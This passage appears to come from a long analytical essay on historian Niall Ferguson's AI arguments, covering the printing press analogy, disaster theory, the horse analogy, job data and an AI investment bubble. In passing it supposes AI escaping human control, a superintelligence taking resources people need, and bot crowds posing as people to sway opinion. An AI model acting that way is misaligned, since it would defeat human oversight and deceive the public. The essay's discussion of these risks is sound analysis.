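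### The quarrel with Harari

Another historian, Yuval Noah Harari, had already given print, witches and AI a prominent place in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI. Ferguson (2025) reviewed the book harshly in *The Doom Nexus*. He called Harari a "prophet of doom" whose alarmism about AI rests on shallow scholarship, and concluded that Harari's books sold because of their doom-mongering, not their history.

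According to Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari uses the witch hunts to attack the naive belief that more information drives out error. Ferguson used the same example for much the same purpose in 2018. They differ mainly in the lessons they draw. Ferguson is interested in how networks break hierarchies and then fight among themselves. Harari argues that print alone did not produce modern science, which also needed institutions that reward people for finding mistakes, such as scientific academies. Harari's point is more useful for deciding what to do about AI, because it suggests building similar institutions.

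Ferguson isn't the only reviewer to find *Nexus* thin. Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari* also concluded that the story doesn't stand up to much scrutiny. But Ferguson is an odd person to accuse the book of alarmism, since he had predicted that language models might set off a civil war, and 18 months after the review he published an essay called *AIpocalypse Now*. Critics have also accused him of shallowness. PopMatters' *‘Doom’ Illustrates Niall Ferguson’s Historical Flaws* called his book on disasters erudite but compared his manner to that of a glib history teacher in an Alan Bennett play, a character Bennett reportedly based partly on Ferguson. A slower writer would have caught Ferguson's mistakes about the cloning law and the chatbots' estimates of extinction.

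### Copying and conversing

Everyone who bought a printed pamphlet by Luther got the same text, so his opponents could read it and print an answer. A language model writes something new for each user and can respond to that person's doubts. Nobody else sees the conversation, so nobody can publish a reply. AI could be worse than print in this respect, and Ferguson's case would be stronger if he made more of it.

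Another difference weakens Ferguson's comparison of AI with the printing press. He compared the internet with print because nobody could control either from the center. The most popular chatbots, however, run in the data centers of a few companies, and any of these companies can change the answers that millions of people get. By his own account of communications, that looks more like the telephone exchange than the press. The danger would then be that a company or government uses this central control for propaganda, and religious war would be a poor guide to that danger. Models that anyone can download and alter are more like the press.

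A hub might also make people more alike. In 2026 Ferguson cited evidence from John Burn-Murdoch, a journalist at the *Financial Times*, suggesting that language models draw opinions together, whereas print and social media divided them. Homogenization had already come up in the 2023 column. Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, had asked GPT-4 how language models might damage culture, and it listed both homogenization and manipulation. Ferguson told Hoffman that manipulation was a "much, much bigger problem." Homogenization may be the bigger one, and greater agreement is an improvement only if people agree on something true.

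Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed that a model can change minds when it argues openly and with facts, which is closer to teaching than to manipulation. Their experiment did not test the scenario Ferguson and Levin describe, in which a crowd of bots pretend to be ordinary people who all agree. That scenario remains the most plausible version of Ferguson's worry.

### Slow adaptation

Others have drawn calmer lessons from print, generally without mentioning Ferguson. Media theorist Jeff Jarvis said in the World Economic Forum interview *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2024) that we shouldn't fear AI. The technology isn't dangerous, he said, but "we can be dangerous with it." This is close to what Ferguson and Levin say about algorithms magnifying our vices, though Jarvis is much less worried.

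Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues (2025) go further in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that a large model is a new way for people to use what others have written and learned, and that it belongs with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They think it is a mistake to treat such models mainly as intelligent agents. If they are right, Ferguson's image of aliens is misleading and the printing press is a much better guide. The comparison with print works well for a chatbot that answers questions, but less well for a model like Mythos, which can do things a book can't, such as break into computers.

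For the uses of AI that it fits, the comparison implies a different kind of policy from arms control. Europe developed newspapers, scientific journals, copyright and libel law, and eventually more religious tolerance, mostly country by country and without a treaty to limit printing. Similarly, the United States could require social media users to prove they are human, or make platforms liable for fake accounts, whether or not China did the same.

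Adapting to print took a long time. The first newspaper appeared in 1605, about 150 years after Gutenberg's Bible, and England's first copyright act came in 1710. The blog post *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023) criticized Eric Schmidt, among others, for skipping this kind of history when he compared AI with print. Ferguson does cover it, focusing on the wars in between. If today's changes really are ten times faster, his 130 years of conflict would shrink to 13, and courts and legislatures would have to move faster than they usually do.

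Adaptation can also go wrong by giving someone too much control. In 2025 Ferguson told Gardels that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter was "very desirable" because it broke the political monopoly of the big platforms. A year later, he and Levin complained about how much antisemitism Musk's platform allowed. Both concerns are reasonable, but the history of print doesn't show how to address them together.

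In *AI's great brain robbery*, Ferguson accepts that chatbots are here to stay and proposes that university students spend part of their time in a "cloister" without devices, reading printed books and writing by hand, and use AI freely outside it. He is a founding trustee of the University of Austin, so he is in a position to try this there.

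## What do pandemics, crashes and the fate of the horse suggest about the harm to expect?

Ferguson set out a theory of disasters in *Doom*, which he wrote during the first year of Covid, before he had much to say about AI. In his theory, a few enormous pandemics, earthquakes, wars and financial crises cause most of the damage, and the sizes of such disasters don't follow a bell curve as people's heights do. The Belfer Center's page on *Doom* says that "there is no cycle of history" to help us anticipate the next one.

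He also argues that all disasters are partly man-made. An earthquake in an empty desert kills nobody, so the death toll depends on where people live and how well they build. In a podcast with City Journal (2021), he said he borrowed this idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who had made the same argument about famines.

The book sorts disasters using three animals borrowed from other writers. A gray rhino is a danger people can see coming from far away. A black swan is an event so far outside people's experience that they don't foresee it. A dragon king is an event too extreme even for the statistics that allow for very large disasters, and Ferguson uses the term for events whose consequences go far beyond the deaths. His example is the First World War, which also brought the Russian Revolution and broke up three empires. By contrast, hardly anyone remembers the influenza pandemic of 1957–58,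 although it killed many people.

A disaster can change from one animal into another. Experts had predicted a pandemic for decades, but when Covid arrived people called it unprecedented.

An AI disaster could be any of the three. A cyberattack by criminals using AI would be a gray rhino, because so many people have warned of one. If a model escaped human control in a way nobody had imagined, people would probably call it a black swan, despite years of general warnings. Either could become a dragon king, depending on its consequences.

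None of this shows how likely a disaster is. In 2021, in a passage that Quillette's review of *Doom* quotes, Ferguson wrote that it was "impossible to attach more than made-up probabilities" to possible future disasters, though five years later he asked chatbots for such probabilities.

### Failure in the middle

Ferguson thinks people are too quick to blame leaders. His favorite example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Reporters suspected NASA had hurried the launch so President Reagan could mention it in a speech. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, found that engineers put the chance of a fatal failure at about one in 100, while managers reported one in 100,000. The engineers were about right, since NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

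Ferguson saw a similar failure in the American response to Covid. He told the Hoover Institution in 2021 that the Centers for Disease Control had made testing harder by stopping anyone outside government from providing it. The country also failed to trace contacts, enforce quarantines or protect care homes. He thought Trump made many mistakes, but that they did not explain most of the deaths.

Ferguson exaggerated when he told City Journal that the big technology companies had not seriously attempted a contact-tracing app. Apple and Google released the software for one in May 2020, though many states never used it.

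The United States had plenty of pandemic plans, and in 2019 a survey by the Economist Intelligence Unit and Johns Hopkins ranked it the best-prepared country in the world. Ferguson concluded that governments should stop trying to prepare for every prophecy and learn to react quickly, as Taiwan did when it doubted China's assurances that the new disease wasn't passing between people. He also wanted "circuit breakers", ways to interrupt a network before something spreads through it. Direct flights from Wuhan to New York and San Francisco continued until January 23, 2020, which he called insane.

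Taiwan had recorded only 11 deaths when Ferguson praised it. More than 17,000 people later died there, mostly after the Omicron variant arrived, though its death rate stayed far below America's. Its fast reaction delayed the spread of the virus, and in the meantime other people developed vaccines.

Jared Marcel Pollen, the novelist who reviewed *Doom* for Quillette, liked the book but gave more weight to trust. He wrote that high-trust countries such as South Korea and Sweden did best in spring 2020, and that countries where people distrusted the government did badly. Sweden is a poor example, because its death rate that spring was several times those of its Nordic neighbors. Still, distrust is a problem for Ferguson's advice, because a quick order does little good if people ignore it.

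Another problem is that Taiwan and South Korea also have bureaucracies, and theirs worked. Ferguson attributes this to what they had learned from SARS and MERS, two earlier and smaller outbreaks. If he is right, small AI accidents could be very valuable, provided someone investigates them properly and the people in charge listen.

### The next 9/11

In his June working paper, Ferguson had already described some ways AI could cause the disasters he warned of in *AIpocalypse Now*, from another 9/11 to a world war. Criminals could use AI to attack the national payments system. He also quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared that someone could use biological data to make something "10 times worse than Covid." In August Ferguson added two scenarios, one in which a model empties the accounts of a medium-size bank and another in which a cyberwar between the superpowers turns into a real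 war.

The 9/11 comparison fits the danger from criminals and terrorists. Nineteen hijackers turned airliners into weapons, and a small group might use a commercial AI model the same way. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, but the wars that followed killed far more, so the damage from an AI attack could also depend heavily on how governments responded.

Ferguson used 9/11 differently in 2021, when he told City Journal that nobody gets any credit for the absence of a second attack. Kissinger called this the problem of conjecture. A leader who acts early accepts a definite loss to prevent a disaster that might never have happened, and voters don't reward that choice.

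His reaction to the AI companies in September 2026 is therefore a little odd, because they were proposing to act early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. Ferguson called the response "nonrational" and joked that the probability of rational decision-making falls to zero once everyone is talking about an issue. He also described the proposed slowdown as a pause, but Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast."

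Ferguson had reasons to be suspicious of warnings from people at Anthropic. One researcher had just quit the company because he thought the race was out of control, and its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Ferguson replied that people at Anthropic had said such things for years, and that doing so had once helped them raise money. He also quoted David Sacks, who thought the companies were worried about "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a cyberattack. That may be true, but a company would worry about liability only if it thought such an attack could happen.

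*Doom* also gives a reason to favor Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, which Ferguson mentions only in passing and with some sarcasm. If a manager reported a risk of one in 100 as one in 100,000, those evaluators, working inside the company, might find out before the launch, whereas Feynman found out only afterwards.

Political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, is skeptical of AI alarm in general. He notes that after the First World War, a British prime minister and many others predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said the world was moving "ineluctably" toward a nuclear war. Mueller is right that eminent people have often been much too sure of doom. But most of the kinds of disaster on Ferguson's list do keep happening, and the war people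 feared after 1918 did come and killed tens of millions, even though armies made little use of gas.

### Viruses and models

Ferguson's circuit breakers are easier to build for AI than for a virus, because AI models reach the public through companies that choose to release them. About 20 percent of people infected with Covid caused 80 percent of its spread, and health officials had to work out who they were. Everyone already knows which companies run the most popular AI models, and those companies can cut off a customer or withdraw a model within hours, unless they have let people download the model.

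Speed is a bigger problem. Taiwan had weeks to respond to the news from Wuhan, but a cyberattack can do its damage before anyone responds. An AI-designed disease, by contrast, would spread from person to person like any other disease. Once it was spreading, tests, quarantines and vaccine factories would matter far more than anything a company did to the model.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put more effort into defenses of this kind. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They think the speed at which people and organizations change will set the pace of AI's effects.

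This is close to the advice in *Doom*. By 2026, though, Ferguson was mostly proposing prevention, through limits on releasing models and a treaty with China. Governments can pursue both prevention and resilience, and better vaccine factories would be useful whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. But such resilience won't help much if machines replace people altogether, a possibility Ferguson raises with the horse analogy.

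### Are we the horses?

Ferguson takes the comparison with horses from Matthew Lowenstein, a Hoover colleague who studies the history of Chinese finance. Lowenstein explained his 2023 paper on the subject in an interview with the Hoover Institution. For nearly 6,000 years, better human technology generally meant more work for horses. Some people in the nineteenth century worried that canals, railways or even bicycles would replace horses. Railways took over the long journeys, but they moved so many more people and goods that horses gained more work on short journeys than they lost on long ones. By Ferguson's figures, the number of horses in Britain grew from about 1.3 million in 1811 to 3.3 million in 1911.

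Then trucks, tractors and combine harvesters took over nearly all the work that horses still did. The number of American farm horses fell 92 percent, from a peak of about 20 million between 1910 and 1920 to 1.6 million in 1974. Ferguson describes the result as "population collapse" rather than unemployment.

The comparison with horses is a good answer to the argument that technology will always create new jobs because it always has. Someone in 1911 who looked at the previous hundred years would have concluded that machines were good for horses.

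Ferguson quotes Greg Ip of *The Wall Street Journal*, who gives the usual reply that new technology puts some people out of work but makes others more productive, creates new businesses, and lowers prices, leaving people more money to spend on other things. Economies have adapted this way so far, but the new spending creates jobs only if people can still do some of the work better or more cheaply than machines. Ferguson's example is bank tellers. Cash machines didn't eliminate them, but he thinks smartphones probably did.

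Seb Krier, in a more careful reply, argues that people keep a comparative advantage as long as a person working with a human-level AI does even slightly better than the AI alone. Ferguson objects that Krier doesn't say how long that will last. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a decent wage. A horse that could earn its owner two dollars a day wasn't worth keeping if it ate three dollars' worth of oats.

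The horse comparison fails because people can have a say in what happens to them. Owners decided how many horses to breed, but people own houses, shares and the AI companies themselves, and they can vote to tax those companies and share out the money. If AI did most of the work, a country could have very few jobs and still be comfortable. This would depend on voters keeping their power once the government no longer needed their labor or taxes. People who have no political power to begin with would have little reason to expect a share of the money.

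Ferguson extends the population collapse to humans by suggesting that our birth rates are falling because "we sense our obsolescence." This is unconvincing, because South Korea's birth rate fell below the replacement level in the 1980s, long before people there used chatbots.

Lowenstein's own argument is more frightening because it is about superintelligence with its own goals. People were fond of horses, he says, but not fond enough to keep setting aside huge areas of land to feed them. An AI could take resources we need without hating us. Votes and property would protect us only if the AI respected them. This argument depends on our losing control of such a system, and the history of the horse is not evidence of whether we will.

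If AI replaces people as machines replaced horses, it is slightly comforting that the United States still has about 7 million horses, according to Ferguson, because people enjoy riding them. Lowenstein doesn't find this comforting and wants to slow AI down dramatically or stop it. Ferguson's limits on public releases would do little to prevent this replacement, since a company could keep its best model private and use it to do other people's jobs.

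### The jobs so far

There is some evidence that AI is already hurting young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 6 percent in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, or by 16 percent after he controlled for other factors. His critics say he has mixed up the effect of AI with that of other causes, such as higher interest rates. Steven Davis, another economist Ferguson cites, expects any "AI shock" to be less painful than the loss of factory jobs to China after 2001, because it would be spread more evenly around the country.

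Ferguson also describes a piece of fiction by Citrini Research, written as if from the future, in which AI pushes American unemployment to 10.2 percent by June 2028. Companies lay off office workers, the workers spend less, and other companies respond by buying more AI to cut costs.

This hasn't happened yet. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America, although employers shed 6,000 jobs that month. To match the story, unemployment would have to rise by more than six percentage points in 19 months, somewhat faster than it rose in the crisis of 2008. *Fortune* reported that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, whereas American employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month.

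Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend. Lowenstein's history gives reason for some caution about that number, because the railways also increased demand for horses. Low unemployment today is evidence against the claim that AI has already made workers redundant, but it is much weaker evidence about what will happen if AI becomes better than people at nearly everything.

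### The bubble

Ferguson considers a stock market crash the "less speculative" danger. He assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will spend between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. At the top of that range, a 10 percent return would mean $900 billion in annual profit after paying for energy and depreciation, the cost of equipment wearing out. He says this implies $2.7 trillion in annual revenue, which assumes the companies keep a third of their sales as profit. On the same assumptions, spending $4 trillion would require $1.2 trillion in annual revenue.

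The larger figure may even be too low. If everything the companies bought wore out in five years, depreciation would be $1.8 trillion a year. Adding the $900 billion profit makes $2.7 trillion, before electricity and staff costs. Buildings last much longer than chips, so the true depreciation would be lower, but revenue on this scale would still equal more than 8 percent of annual US output.

Ferguson has called the peak of AI hype too early before. In the 2024 Bloomberg column that BQ Prime also ran, he wrote that Amazon and Salesforce expected little revenue from AI in the near term, and he took this as the first sign of "a hype cycle passing its peak." Two years later he was discussing investment of up to $9 trillion. He was fairer to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. He thought its sales and margins looked better than those of Cisco, its counterpart in the dot-com boom.

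The harm from a crash depends largely on who financed the boom. When dot-com shares collapsed in 2000, shareholders took most of the losses, and unemployment peaked at 6.3 percent. In 2008 the losses hit banks that had lent heavily against houses, and unemployment reached 10 percent. Ferguson expects a rising share of AI spending to come from the bond market rather than the companies' own cash, which would make a crash more dangerous.

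A crash probably wouldn't end AI, just as the one in 2000 didn't end the internet. A financial crisis caused by a cyberattack would need a different remedy from one caused by a bubble, because better security might protect a bank's accounts but can't make a bad investment profitable.

### Luddites, cloning and data centers

Ferguson expects a crash to magnify the public's revolt against AI. But in his 2024 column, the Luddites failed to stop mechanization, as did the textile workers who smashed machines in London in 1675 and in Leicester in 1773. He added that few of the people whose jobs AI threatens belong to unions. Only 1.3 percent of American workers in financial services and 2.3 percent in professional and business services were members.

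Ferguson mentioned the Hollywood strikes of 2023, in which AI was a central issue, but didn't say how they ended. The Writers Guild won a contract under which studios can't require writers to use AI. Unions can therefore win limits on how employers use AI, but most office workers have no comparable union.

Alarm over human cloning, Ferguson's example of successful political resistance, led to some restrictions, but not to the ban he cited. In 1997 President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and California banned the practice for five years.

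States are ahead of Congress again. The Hoover paper reports that state legislatures had introduced about 370 AI measures in 2026, nearly a third of them in chambers led by Republicans. The White House wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI development. In one poll, 76 percent of Americans favored regulation, as did almost 80 percent of Trump voters.

The most effective resistance so far may be local. According to Data Center Watch, which Ferguson cites, opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 data-center projects worth $156 billion in 2025. A town can refuse a building permit, a power the Luddites never had. But a company that can't build in Kentucky can try another state or country, and a model trained there will work just as well in Kentucky.
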